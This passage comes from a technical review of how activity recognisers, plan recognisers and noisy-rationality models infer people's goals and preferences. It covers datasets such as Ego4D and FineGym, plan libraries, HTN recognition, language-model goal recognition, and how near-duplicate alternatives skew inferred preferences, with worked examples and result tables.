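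The theory predicts that people's answers to a question like Anscombe's "Why?" will depend on when an observer asks, so asking people what they are doing may not remove the problem of choosing a level. While her payment is going through normally, Maya may say that she is helping her brother, but if the app freezes, she may say that she is trying to get a button to work. Both answers are honest, and her values have not changed. The coffee experiment also suggests that asking while she is struggling with the button is risky. If a program asks her then whether she is trying to be more careful with money, she may adopt that suggestion and act on it.

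### How a program learns to label video

An activity recogniser is usually a neural network trained on short clips, each of which has a label from a fixed list. The network computes a score z for every label and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(label k | clip) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The sum runs over all the labels in the list. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to make the annotator's chosen label more probable. The network then gives each new clip the most probable label. The formula has the same form as the noisy-rationality model, but its options are the labels in the list, and the person in the video may never have considered most of them. The probabilities must add up to one, so every clip gets a label from the list, even if only a label such as "background".

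In longer recordings, the program also has to find where each action starts and ends. Researchers compare its segment with the annotator's by *intersection over union*, the time that both segments cover divided by the time that at least one of them covers. Suppose the annotator marks an action from second 10 to second 20 and the program marks it from second 15 to second 25. They overlap for 5 seconds out of 15, which gives 0.33. *HiERO* (2025) reports results at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, so this prediction would count as correct at 0.3 but not at 0.5.

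### What the levels in a dataset mean

A label list can become finer by dividing events into kinds or into parts. A double turn is a kind of turn, and adding salt is a part of making a dressing. Zacks and Tversky (2001), in *Event structure in perception and conception*, call a division into kinds a taxonomy and a division into parts a partonomy.

The finer labels in FineGym, a collection of gymnastics clips, mostly distinguish more specific kinds of action. Its two common versions have 99 and 288 labels. *Let's Split Up* (2026), a paper on splitting a classifier's categories into finer ones, groups these labels under broader headings. For example, the balance beam heading "turn in tuck" covers separate labels for 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 turns.

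In Ego4D Goal-Step, each finer level of description divides an action into parts. The dataset covers 480 hours of video from cameras that people wore during everyday activities, and its annotators marked goals, the steps towards each goal, and substeps within the steps. According to *HiERO*, it has about 48,000 step segments, with labels from a list of 501. *Ego-Exo4D* (2023) describes a related dataset whose annotators choose each label from a tree. One path runs from making cucumber and tomato salad, to preparing the dressing, to putting things in a bowl or jar, to adding salt.

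The difference matters for preference inference because an observer who divides an action into parts assumes more decisions, while one who divides it into narrower kinds does not. If an observer replaces "turn" with five kinds of turn, the gymnast still performs one action, though the observer is likely to compare it with more alternatives.

Even the names of the levels do not mean the same thing in different datasets. *Open-ended Hierarchical Streaming Video Understanding with Vision Language Models* (2025) gives average lengths for goals, steps and substeps in three collections of video. The researchers generated the labels used for the Goal-Step figures, but steps in the original annotations have a similar average length of 51 seconds.

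| Collection | Goal | Step | Substep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego4D Goal-Step, generated labels | 1,532 seconds | 46 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Ego-Exo4D | 308 seconds | 33 seconds | 11 seconds |
| EPIC-Kitchens-100 | 500 seconds | 23 seconds | 3 seconds |

A "step" in EPIC-Kitchens lasts about as long as a "substep" in Goal-Step. A system trained to identify people's steps using EPIC-Kitchens would report about twice as many decisions per hour as one trained using Goal-Step.

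Ego-Exo4D's annotators could not start with a complete list because the people in the videos were not following a script. They began with the steps expected in each activity and added others as needed. A label that one annotator added was visible only during that session. This restriction helps limit the vocabulary, but it also gives annotators a reason to choose an existing label that nearly fits. A shared list helps annotators agree on names, but it doesn't make them agree on boundaries. If the annotators resemble Newtson's viewers, their boundaries will be about as consistent for large units as for small ones, and less consistent for loosely structured activities.

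### Accuracy at coarse and fine levels

Programs assign coarse labels more easily than fine ones. *HieroAction* (2025) tested general vision-language models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, on sports videos. The models could recognise diving or figure skating but had difficulty with finer categories and the official codes for particular moves. Training on labelled examples improved the results significantly. Newer models are much stronger but still have this difficulty. *Recognition-Conditioned Reasoning* (2026) reports that models describe a movement fluently but often then choose a neighbouring label, such as touching for scratching. When another language model grades the description, the fluent writing partly hides the error. This confusion is serious for preference inference because scratching, unlike touching, suggests an itch that the person would like to be rid of.

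Finer lists also leave fewer examples for each label. The 99-label version of FineGym has about 20,000 training clips, or roughly 200 per label. The 288-label version has about 23,000, or roughly 80 per label, and many moves have far fewer because the clips are very unevenly spread. *Fine-Grained Action Recognition with Cross-Attentive Latent Sparse Experts* (2026) therefore reports both overall accuracy, which is the share of all clips that a program labels correctly, and average accuracy per label, which gives rare moves the same weight as common ones. For two earlier methods with high overall accuracy, the average per label was 23.6 and 27.8 points lower.

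A gap of that size means these programs do much worse on rare moves than on common ones. If they mistake a rare move for a common one, the record makes people look more alike than they are. This error matters more for preference inference than for sports broadcasting, because an unusual choice is often the most informative about the person who made it.

Goal-Step could in principle show how accuracy differs between longer and shorter units. But in the step localisation test that *HiERO* describes, researchers train and score programs on steps and substeps without distinguishing them. A program could therefore improve its score by getting better at finding the longer units without improving on the shorter ones.

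Some newer methods don't use step labels. *HiERO-StepG @ Ego4D Step Grounding Challenge* (2026) uses a system trained on short written narrations of what people do. The system groups actions with similar narrations and treats the groups as steps and substeps, so the steps depend on what the narrators thought worth mentioning rather than on a fixed list. *HiMaCon* (2025), a method for training robots, uses neither labels nor narrations. It computes a numerical code for each moment of a demonstration and extends a unit as long as every pair of codes within it differs by less than a threshold ε. A higher ε produces longer units.

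The designer can thus move from fine to coarse units by changing one threshold, but the rule doesn't guarantee that the fine units fit inside the coarse ones. Suppose the code changes steadily throughout a movement. A threshold that allows two moments per unit puts boundaries after moments 2, 4 and 6, while one that allows three puts them after moments 3 and 6. The coarse boundary after moment 3 then splits the fine unit made up of moments 3 and 4. Human viewers' fine and coarse boundaries sometimes fail to line up too, but knowledge of the activity seems to help viewers align them.

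### How programs group clicks and keystrokes

A computer log gives the exact time and target of every click, so a program does not have to recognise the movement. It still has to decide which clicks belong together. Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, study this for programming by demonstration, in which a person performs a task once and a program uses the recording as a guide. Their software cuts the log according to three rules:

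- It starts a new group when the user clicks on a new region of the interface or moves to another page.
- It starts a new group when the type of action changes, for example from navigating to entering data.
- It keeps consecutive keystrokes together when they form one compound operation, such as searching a menu.

The software then gives each group a name, called a subgoal, and a tag for its type. In one recording, someone makes a slide title bold and changes its size to 36 points in seven actions. Three clicks or shortcuts select the title and make it bold, and four more set the size. The software turns these actions into the subgoals "select title element", "apply bold formatting" and "set font size".

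The researchers tested whether this helps an AI agent carry out a task. They used 85 tasks in Google Slides, 43 with vague instructions, such as making a slide look more professional, and 42 with precise ones. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, attempted every task three times in each of five conditions, for 1,275 attempts. It passed a task in a given condition if at least two of the three attempts succeeded.

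| What the agent received besides the instruction | Vague tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.7% |
| A flat list of actions | 86.0% |
| A flat list with type tags | 86.0% |
| Named groups with type tags | 90.7% |
| Named groups with tags, parameters, and the state before and after each group | 90.7% |

On the precise tasks, all five conditions scored between 85.7% and 88.1%, with no significant differences. On the vague ones, the improvement from no recording to named groups was significant (p = 0.031). According to the paper's subtitle, hierarchical structure also beats flat action logs, but the results for individual tasks give this much weaker support. Both the full grouped format and the flat list turned the same six failures into successes. The full grouped format scored 90.7% and the flat list 86.0%, a difference of just two tasks: making a title and subtitle consistent, and making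 a slide look professional. An exact test on two differences in the same direction gives p = 0.5. Out of 129 single attempts with each format, the agent succeeded in 113 with the full grouped format and 110 with the flat list.

The agent passed those two tasks with no recording and failed both when it received the flat list. Xing and colleagues explain that in the first task the list mixed operations on the title with operations on the subtitle, and the agent confused them. Grouping prevented a bad record from doing harm. This seems a plausible benefit, but it needs a larger test with more than one model.

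The experiment also measured something different from preference inference. For the vague tasks, a program checked whether the agent had made a reasonable change, not whether the change suited the person who recorded the demonstration. An agent could pass the "look professional" task by choosing a font that the person hates. The rules might divide Maya's transfer into "choose recipient", "enter amount" and "confirm payment". These actions would still leave out her promise and the longer-term goals that newer systems try to infer from screenshots.

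### What a fixed list hides from later inference

Once a program has reduced behaviour to labels, later inference can use only the differences those labels preserve. The example of the pilot's reflexive blow showed how a classifier can determine what counts as a choice. Much of the lost information is more ordinary, and some of it is good evidence about what people want.

Hesitation is one example. Maya might confirm her transfer at once or hold her thumb over the button for forty seconds, but both become "confirm payment". An observer who has only that label will treat her as equally willing in both cases. None of the formats that Xing and colleagues tested includes the time between actions, although the original recording could supply it. An observer who knew about the pause could look for further evidence of why it happened. She may have been reluctant, checking the account number, or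 listening to someone in the room, and the pause alone would not show which.

Labels also tend to omit attempts that people abandon. *Ego-Exo4D*'s annotators mark "keysteps", defined as actions that contribute towards completing a task. Suppose someone making a salad dressing picks up the salt, holds it over the bowl and puts it back. The dressing contains no salt, so there is no "add salt" keystep. An observer initially thinks this person is equally likely to dislike salty food or to like it but be trying to eat less of it. If the probability of picking up the salt and putting it back is 0.02 in the first case and 0.30 in the second, seeing it would raise the observer's belief in the second from 50% to 94%. The list of completed steps is the same in both cases, so it would leave the belief at 50%. A helpful program might offer a salt substitute in the second case, but it would be no use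 in the first.

Abandoned attempts also reveal alternatives. If Maya types $500, deletes it and enters $200, the raw log shows that she considered the larger amount, but a summary that reads "enter amount: $200" omits this.

Labels for mistakes can fail to record what the person did. *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (2026) examines EgoOops, a set of 50 videos in which people follow a standard procedure and sometimes make mistakes. The annotations for these mistakes often describe only the departure from the procedure, as in "correct errors in steps 1 and 2". Such labels may be enough for a program that warns people about errors, but using them to infer preferences means assuming that the person wanted to follow the procedure. The label "omitted step 4" could describe someone who forgot the onions in a recipe or someone who left them out because they hate onions.

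Ego-Exo4D's annotators also mark each keystep as essential or optional. The optional steps are often the most informative about preferences, so deleting them to get cleaner data can discard useful evidence. Everyone who makes a cucumber and tomato salad has to cut up cucumber, so we can infer little from that step except that they wanted the salad. Whether they peel it first or arrange the slices in a ring depends much more on what they like. *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* keeps all the available steps in its source procedures, partly to preserve a faithful record of what happened.

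An action with two purposes causes a different problem, because the usual recogniser gives its labels probabilities that must sum to one. For Larry, who went to the barber for a haircut and would also have liked a soda, it might give 0.6 to "going for a haircut" and 0.4 to "going to buy a drink". A later program would treat this as uncertainty about which one he was doing, when he could have been doing both. Designers can avoid this by giving each label its own yes-or-no output, so that both can have a high probability. The network would still need training clips in which annotators had marked both purposes, and an annotator who sees Larry leave with shorter hair and no bottle has no reason to mark buying a drink.

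## How does plan recognition get from actions to goals?

Plan recognition means inferring a person's goal or plan from some of its actions. It usually starts from actions that a person or an activity recogniser has already named. Given "fill kettle", a plan recogniser estimates whether the person is making tea, and perhaps whether the tea is for a guest. Most modern plan recognisers give the candidate goals probabilities that add up to one, as the activity recogniser did with Larry's haircut and soda. This causes a problem when one goal on the list is part of another.

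### Plan libraries

Early systems relied on a plan library, a list of the plans people might follow and the steps in each. In 1986, Henry Kautz and James Allen published a general theory of how to reason from such a library, and *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) sets it out in full. One of Kautz's examples has four top-level events: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods, while robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to a bank.

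Suppose an observer learns that someone got a gun. The library alone doesn't imply that the person is hunting or robbing a bank, because people might get guns for other reasons. Kautz assumes that the library is complete, which leaves only those two explanations. If the person then goes to a bank, they could be robbing it, or they could be cashing a cheque on the way to a hunting trip. Kautz prefers the explanation with the fewest top-level events, so the observer concludes that this is a robbery. If the observer knows that nobody is robbing the bank, it concludes instead that the person is cashing a cheque and going hunting.

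When several explanations are equally simple, the recogniser concludes only what they have in common. Someone making marinara sauce could be making spaghetti marinara or chicken marinara, so the recogniser infers that they are preparing a meal but not which dish. In this system, "making spaghetti marinara" is a more specific description of "preparing a meal", so both can be certain at once.

The designer of a plan library has to list every way of achieving every goal in advance, so this approach suits only stereotyped behaviour. The designer also has to decide which events need no further explanation. Kautz concedes that these top-level events may be hard to define in general and that "stay alive" may be the only one. For actions that belong to no plan, he suggests adding a top-level event called Error, so the recogniser can treat them as mistakes.

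### Turning costs into probabilities

In 2009 Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner replaced the library with a planner, a program that finds an efficient sequence of actions leading to a goal. The planner needs only a description of what each action requires and what it changes. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (2016) shows how to translate a library into such a description, which makes library-based recognition a special case of planner-based recognition. The 2009 version accepted a goal only if the observed actions fitted an optimal plan for it, so one wasted step could rule out every goal.

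The following year Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced this yes-or-no test with probabilities. For each candidate goal G and observed actions O, the method works as follows:

1. The planner finds the cheapest plan for G that includes the observed actions in order, possibly with other actions in between.
2. The planner finds the cheapest plan for G that does not include them in order.
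3. The program subtracts the second cost from the first to get the difference Δ. A negative Δ means that the observed actions save the person effort.
4. The program converts the difference into a likelihood, P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)). This is noisy rationality applied to a choice between two plans.
5. The program combines the likelihoods with the goals' prior probabilities by Bayes' rule, as in Bayesian IRL, to get each goal's posterior (updated) probability.

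Suppose someone fills a kettle in a kitchen where the hot tap is broken. Every step costs 1 unit, β is 1, and the observer initially considers making tea and washing up equally likely. Making tea takes 6 steps with the kettle and 8 without it, because heating water in a saucepan is awkward. Washing up takes 9 steps either way.

| Goal | Cheapest plan with the kettle | Cheapest plan without it | Δ | Likelihood | Posterior |
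|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make tea | 6 | 8 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Wash up | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Filling the kettle is part of an optimal plan for making tea and of one for washing up, so the 2009 method could not have told the two goals apart. The newer method can, because it also measures how much worse the person's plan for each goal would be without filling the kettle. Someone making tea has a good reason to fill it, while someone washing up could just as easily have used a saucepan.

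The method also works when someone does not take the most direct route. In Ramírez and Geffner's example, a walker on an 11-by-11 grid with six possible destinations takes an indirect route to destination E. The route fits no optimal plan for any of the six, so the earlier method would have rejected every destination. The newer method favours A, B and C for the first three steps, C and D after step 7, and E alone after step 11.

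The formula does not depend on how many plans achieve a goal. If four equally good plans lead to a goal and only one contains the observed actions, the method gives those actions a likelihood of 0.5, although someone choosing at random among the four would perform them only a quarter of the time. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this approximation. It probably matters most for broad goals, such as "have a nice evening", which people can achieve in many ways.

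A more serious limitation for preference inference is that the observer has to know the cost of each action beforehand. Ramírez and Geffner set every cost to 1 in their experiments. Suppose someone wants tea but hates the kettle's whistle and fills a saucepan instead. The method mistakenly treats this dislike of the kettle as evidence of a different goal. It calculates that using the saucepan adds 2 units to the cost of making tea, gives that choice a likelihood of 0.12 if the goal is tea, and lowers the probability of tea from 50% to 19%.

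Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem. In the kitchen problems, the candidate goals were making breakfast, lunch or dinner. With an optimal planner, the true meal was among the most probable goals in 88% of problems when the program received a tenth of the actions, and in all of them when it received half or more. In another test, someone stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. After a tenth of the actions, the true word was always among the most probable, but on average six words were tied for first place.

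### When one goal contains another

A third possible goal is "host a guest". In this kitchen, hosting always includes making tea and takes 15 steps with the kettle or 17 without it. The difference is again −2 and the likelihood again 0.88. If the observer gives all three goals equal priors, the posteriors are 0.39 for making tea, 0.39 for hosting a guest and 0.22 for washing up.

The probability of making tea has fallen from 0.64 to 0.39, although the person has done nothing new. A kitchen robot that fetches the milk whenever tea is more than 50% likely would have fetched it before but would not now. The calculation treats making tea and hosting a guest as mutually exclusive, even though anyone hosting a guest in this kitchen is also making tea. A person can have goals at different levels at the same time, so the probabilities of those goals should not have to sum to 1.

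One repair is to make the entries exclusive by reading "make tea" as "make tea without a guest". The probability that the person is making tea is then the sum of two entries, 0.78. This is higher than the original 0.64 because giving three entries equal priors raised the prior probability of tea from a half to two thirds. The observer can correct this by giving each kind of tea-making a prior of a quarter and washing up a half. The posteriors become 0.32 for tea without a guest, 0.32 for tea with one and 0.36 for washing up, and the total for tea returns to 0.64. However, washing up is now the most probable single entry, so a program that picked the top entry would get ready to dry the dishes.

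Such lists occur in practice. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's tests, the observed person is a hacker, and the candidate goals are combinations of up to three attacks on three servers. A plan for two attacks also achieves the goal of carrying out either one, so to calculate the probability that one server is in danger, a program has to add up the probabilities of all the combinations that include an attack on it.

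Another repair is to weigh goals separately at each level. *Fast Hierarchical Goal Schema Recognition* (Blaylock and Allen, 2006) describes a recogniser that learns from a collection of plans and makes a prediction at every level of the hierarchy. In the kitchen, it could compare making tea with washing up at the lower level, and hosting a guest with spending the morning alone at the higher one. Blaylock and Allen point out that such a recogniser may identify a subgoal while the top-level goal is still unclear. The robot could then fetch milk for the tea before inferring whether the person is hosting a guest.

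### Hierarchical task networks

A *hierarchical task network* (HTN) describes how large tasks break down into smaller ones. It contains compound tasks, such as making soup, and primitive tasks, such as chopping an onion, which a person can carry out directly. Each compound task has one or more *methods*, and each method lists subtasks and any constraints on their order. A planner replaces each compound task with the subtasks from one of its methods until only primitive tasks remain. It also checks that each primitive task is possible at that point in the plan.

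Höller, Behnke and colleagues introduced a recogniser of this kind in *Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning* (2018). They define a person's goals as the topmost tasks in the network. Their kitchen benchmark has 5 starters, 30 main courses and 5 desserts, which combine into more than 1,000 menus. Many menus begin with the same steps, so if a cook has made a starter and a main course, the recogniser can't determine whether the meal is finished or a dessert is coming.

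Some goals can't be told apart by the actions that achieve them. Höller and colleagues also used a disaster-relief benchmark in which one goal is to provide temporary heating for a particular person. The steps are to generate electricity where that person is and turn on the heat. If several people are there, the same steps could be meant to help any of them, and the recogniser did badly on this goal. Höller and colleagues advise designers to avoid such structures in models meant for recognition. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a designer who wants to infer preferences can't always avoid them, because people do act for the sake of a particular person.

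The 2018 recogniser returns a single answer with no probability attached. Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, add probabilities by imagining that the observed actions arise in three stages:

1. The person breaks the goal down into primitive actions, choosing cheaper methods more often according to a softmax formula.
2. The person puts the actions in order, choosing at random among those that are possible at each moment.
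3. The observer sees some or all of the actions up to an unknown point in the plan.

Adding up the probabilities of every possible breakdown and ordering would take too long, so the program finds one plan that contains the observed actions and one that need not, then divides the first plan's probability by the second's. Ramírez and Geffner instead required the second plan to avoid the observed actions.

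The last stage can make a narrowly described goal more probable than a broader one because its plan has fewer steps. Zhang and colleagues assume in their experiments that the observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in a plan. If filling the kettle is the first step, the chance of arriving just after it is 1 in 7 for the 6-step tea plan and 1 in 16 for the 15-step hosting plan, counting the moment before each plan begins. With equal priors and no other goals, making tea gets a probability of 0.70 and hosting a guest gets 0.30. This is a sensible way to compare "tea and nothing more" with "tea as part of a visit", but the observer shouldn't conclude that the person is probably not hosting anyone because hosting takes longer. How often guests come should count for much more, and the observer has to include that in the prior.

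The framework's definitions allow the tea error because they permit compound and primitive tasks in the same set of candidate goals and require the candidates' probabilities to sum to one. The kitchen benchmark avoids the problem because each candidate is a complete menu, so a menu with dessert and a menu without it can't both be correct for the same meal.

Zhang and colleagues compared their recogniser with the 2018 one on this benchmark. The table shows the share of problems in which each recogniser found the true menu when given every action so far.

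| Share of the plan observed | 2018 recogniser, single answer | New recogniser, top answer | True menu in its top three | True menu in its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0% | 10.5% | 19.8% | 22.3% |
| 40% | 32.6% | 44.0% | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| 60% | 80.9% | 75.5% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 91.5% | 80.3% | 96.3% | 100.0% |

The new recogniser's top answer is better than the 2018 recogniser's early in the meal and worse later. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the new recogniser's advantage when it may name three or five menus, but the 2018 recogniser had only one guess. They suggest that the older method benefited because the cooks in the benchmark followed optimal plans, but Höller and colleagues, who created the benchmark, say that its plans may be suboptimal. The new recogniser also took longer, at 23.9 seconds per problem against 5.1.

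To save time, the program picks five candidate menus and calculates probabilities only for those. When it has seen 20% of the plan, the true menu is missing from the five in 78% of problems, yet their probabilities add up to one. A later program that treated these as the true probabilities would be far too confident in the five menus.

On the disaster-relief benchmark, the new recogniser had the true goal among its top three in 65% of problems after observing a tenth of the plan, while the 2018 recogniser's accuracy was 30%. Both reached 100% after three tenths. Zhang and colleagues excluded problems that took the older recogniser too long to solve.

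### Actions that fit no goal

A cook who is making soup may pick up a plate for an unrelated reason. If no method for making soup includes that action, the 2018 recogniser rejects soup as the goal, no matter how many of the cook's other actions fit it. Zhang and colleagues call such an action *exogenous*. Their framework allows for extra actions during a plan, and each one lowers the goal's probability without reducing it to zero.

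They had no planner that could insert extra actions, so they could not test this part of the framework directly and instead showed what goes wrong without it. They took a recording of someone making spaghetti carbonara, which the 2018 recogniser identified correctly, and added one action, putting milk in a second pan. The recogniser then inferred that the cook was making carbonara and vanilla pudding. When the added action was instead putting spaghetti in a third pan, the recogniser found no explanation.

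This is good evidence that the older method is fragile, but not yet that the new one works. Even a working version would have to decide what a stray action means. The milk may be a slip, or it may be for a child who wants a warm drink, and a recogniser whose list contains only menus can't represent that drink. If it treats the milk as noise, it can still infer carbonara, but it discards any evidence about what else the cook cares about.

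### Language models as goal recognisers

A language model is trained on a lot of text about what people do and why, so it might recognise goals without a planner. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested four models on problems about stacking blocks, walking round a campus, delivering packages and moving containers with robots. Each prompt contained the rules of the domain, the starting state, the observed actions and an average of 14.5 candidate goals. The model had to score every goal, with the scores adding up to one, and return the highest-scoring goal or goals.

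For comparison, they used a program based on *landmarks*, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. It scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks that have already appeared. An answer counted as correct if it included the true goal, even if the recogniser returned several goals.

| Recogniser | Correct with 10% of actions | Goals returned | Correct with all actions | Goals returned |
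|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8% | 1.3 | 98.8% | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 4.9 | 96.9% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 4.6 | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 4.1 | 44.8% | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 0.1 | 24.5% | 0.3 |

GPT-OSS appears to beat the landmark program when few actions are visible because it returns nearly five goals at a time. When Gusmão and colleagues divided the credit for each correct answer by the number of goals returned, the landmark program scored 39.4% in that case and GPT-OSS scored 27.6%. With all the actions visible, GPT-OSS scored 94.2% and the landmark program 89.1%. GPT-4o hardly improved as it saw more actions, which Gusmão and colleagues take as a sign that it relied on general knowledge instead of the evidence. Qwen often returned nothing.

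Surprisingly, GPT-OSS, a small model that ran on the researchers' own computer, did much better than GPT-5.4, possibly because it reasoned more. It produced between 6,800 and 11,200 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, while GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200. The prompt also asked for the scores before the explanation, which may have hurt models that reason in the answer itself. The results are therefore a poor guide to what the strongest current models could do with time to reason.

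The prompt did not mention that some actions might be missing. In one problem, GPT-OSS found that the observed sequence was impossible as given and scored every goal equally. The models also gave less weight to goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o tended to favour the one at the top. The order of the list can therefore affect the inferred goal.

### Who wrote the list of goals?

Each of these methods chooses from goals that somebody else supplied.

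| Study | Candidate goals | Who supplied them |
|---|---|---|
| Kautz | Top-level events, such as hunting or robbing a bank | The designer of the library |
| Ramírez and Geffner | From 2 goals per problem to about 20, such as making breakfast, lunch or dinner | The researchers, partly using other teams' plan libraries |
| Höller and colleagues | More than 1,000 menus, and disaster-relief tasks | The researchers, and an earlier benchmark by Blaylock and Allen |
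| Zhang and colleagues | The same menus and tasks, which the program narrowed to five | The two existing benchmarks |
| Gusmão and colleagues | 14.5 goals per problem on average | An existing benchmark, copied into the prompt |

In the four studies that measured accuracy, the list of candidate goals always included the true one, so the scores don't show what a program does when the true goal is missing. You can't detect a missing goal from the posteriors either, because Bayes' rule rescales them to sum to 1, which hides a poor fit. If two goals have equal priors, likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.01 give posteriors of 0.67 and 0.33, the same as likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.4 would.

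Outside a benchmark, nobody can list every possible goal. *IntentVLM*, the video system mentioned earlier, treats the set of possible human goals as "theoretically infinite". *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) reviews several methods that work without a fixed list. One proposes new goals as actions arrive and reweights them by how well they explain those actions. Another uses a language model to score goals written in ordinary words. A robot can also ask the person a question when the answer is likely to be worth the interruption.

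These methods solve the problem of missing goals better than the problem of mixed levels. A language model asked why someone is filling a kettle could easily propose "make tea", "make a hot drink" and "look after a visitor". If the program then gives the three goals probabilities that sum to one, it repeats the tea error, which is harder to address here because no designer has seen the list. The program would need to check which goals include others before comparing them.

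*Act2Intention* (2026) applies open-ended inference to phones. The system divides a stream of taps into segments, describes the intention behind each, and uses the person's past intentions to predict the next one. It then asks the person to confirm the prediction before it acts. This step should catch a wrong goal, but it is less likely to catch one described at an unhelpful level. If the system asked Maya whether she wanted to send her brother $200, she would say yes, but her answer would not reveal the promise.

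## Why does the list of alternatives change the inferred preference?

Like plan recognition, preference inference depends on a list that somebody has to write, in this case the choice set. An observer can record an action perfectly and still infer the wrong preference if the choice set counts one alternative several times or includes something the person never considered.

### Counting one alternative several times

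Suppose Maya pays her brother by bank transfer half the time and in cash the other half. An observer who lists those two alternatives will infer that she likes them equally. Another observer lists bank transfer once and cash three times, as payment in $20, $50 and $100 notes. If Maya liked all four entries equally, a noisily rational model of her would predict cash three quarters of the time. She pays in cash only half the time, so this observer infers that she likes cash less than bank transfer.

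The size of the error follows from the formula. Call the transfer a and cash b, with rewards r_a and r_b. With two alternatives, the denominators cancel and the odds are:

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β × (r_a − r_b))

Taking logarithms gives the inferred difference in reward:

r_a − r_b = ln(P(a) / P(b)) / β

If the observer splits b into k near-copies, each with reward r_b, the sum in the formula contains k terms for cash instead of one. P(b) is now the total probability of all the copies, and the odds become:

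P(a) / P(b) = exp(β × (r_a − r_b)) / k

Maya's behaviour has not changed, so the left-hand side is the same number as before. Solving for the difference now gives:

r_a − r_b = ln(P(a) / P(b)) / β + (ln k) / β

Splitting one alternative into k copies moves the inferred difference by (ln k)/β in favour of the alternative that the observer left whole. If β is 1, three copies move it by 1.10 and ten copies by 2.30. If β is 0.1, the shifts are ten times as large. Watching Maya for longer doesn't reduce the shift, because (ln k)/β doesn't depend on the number of observations.

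The same term has a sensible meaning in economics. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the softmax formula by assuming that each alternative has an extra component of value, which the person knows and the observer doesn't. The formula requires these components to be independent. Someone with more alternatives then has more chances of finding a good one, and a set of k alternatives that are each worth r on average is worth r + (ln k)/β to them. This is reasonable for three restaurants, any of which might have the best menu tonight, but not for three denominations of banknote, unless Maya cares which notes she hands over. The extra term is therefore a mistake only if the observer distinguishes alternatives that make no difference to the person.

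### Luce's axiom and the red bus

Noisy rationality treats near-copies this way because it satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing one alternative over another don't depend on what else is available. If Maya is equally likely to choose a transfer or $50 notes when those are her only options, the two must stay equally likely when the observer adds $20 notes to the list.

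Pitis (2026) explains in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* why this leads to an exponential formula. Suppose the odds of choosing a over b depend only on how much better a is. With three alternatives, the odds of a over c must equal the odds of a over b multiplied by the odds of b over c. Adding two reward differences must therefore multiply the odds, and if better alternatives are always more likely, only an exponential function does this. A designer who uses noisy rationality for three or more alternatives has accepted Luce's axiom, perhaps without realising it.

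The economist Gérard Debreu objected to the axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and his objection became famous as the red bus/blue bus problem. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which half of all travellers prefer red buses to blue ones, and half prefer red buses from company A to red buses from company B. When all three buses are available, the axiom implies that a third of travellers will choose each, so two thirds will take a red bus. But half of all travellers prefer blue buses, and a second company's red buses give them no reason to switch.

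Near-copies are especially likely when a program writes the list. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among 11 equally good replies, 10 of which are paraphrases of one another. The softmax formula gives the paraphrases together 91% of the probability and the other reply 9%.

### What people did when similar routes were available

In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested whether people behave as the axiom predicts. They recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. Each person saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and had to pick a short route that avoided it.

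The 40 people in the control group could go left or right around the obstacle by mirror-image routes. They also saw a longer route through the obstacle, which served as the attention check. In this group, 47.5% went left. The other 37 people saw the same grid with two more right-hand routes, which had the same length and number of turns as the original right-hand route.

The control group made it possible to predict the second group's choices without knowing exactly what people want from a route. Since the control group liked left and right almost equally, the standard model gives each of the four good routes nearly a quarter of the probability and predicts that 23% of the second group will go left. LESS, the model that Bobu and colleagues propose, treats the three right-hand routes as roughly one alternative and predicts 47.5%, as in the control group. The observed share was 41%.

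The result differs significantly from the standard model's prediction (p < 0.05) but not from LESS's (p = 0.4). However, these tests treat the control group's 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. Allowing for sampling error in both groups raises the first p-value to about 0.08. The experiment favours LESS, but more weakly than the published test suggests. Neither model predicted that people would prefer one of the three right-hand routes to the other two.

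The same data can illustrate how much the list matters for preference inference. The following calculation, which Bobu and colleagues did not make, shows what an observer would infer if β is 1 and 41% of people went left.

| Alternatives the observer lists | Share going left if all were equally good | Inferred preference |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate routes | 25% | For left, by about 0.73 |
| Two groups, left and right | 50% | For right, by about 0.36 |

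The two observers have watched the same people but draw opposite conclusions about which side people prefer. Their answers differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. Changing β would rescale both answers, but the observers would still disagree.

### Who decides which alternatives are similar?

LESS starts with the standard formula and divides each route's weight by the route's total similarity to everything on the list, including itself:

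P(route) ∝ exp(reward of route) / total similarity of route

If three right-hand routes are identical, each has a total similarity of 3 and gets a third of its usual weight. Together they count as one alternative, which removes the (ln k)/β shift. Routes that are only somewhat alike lose less weight.

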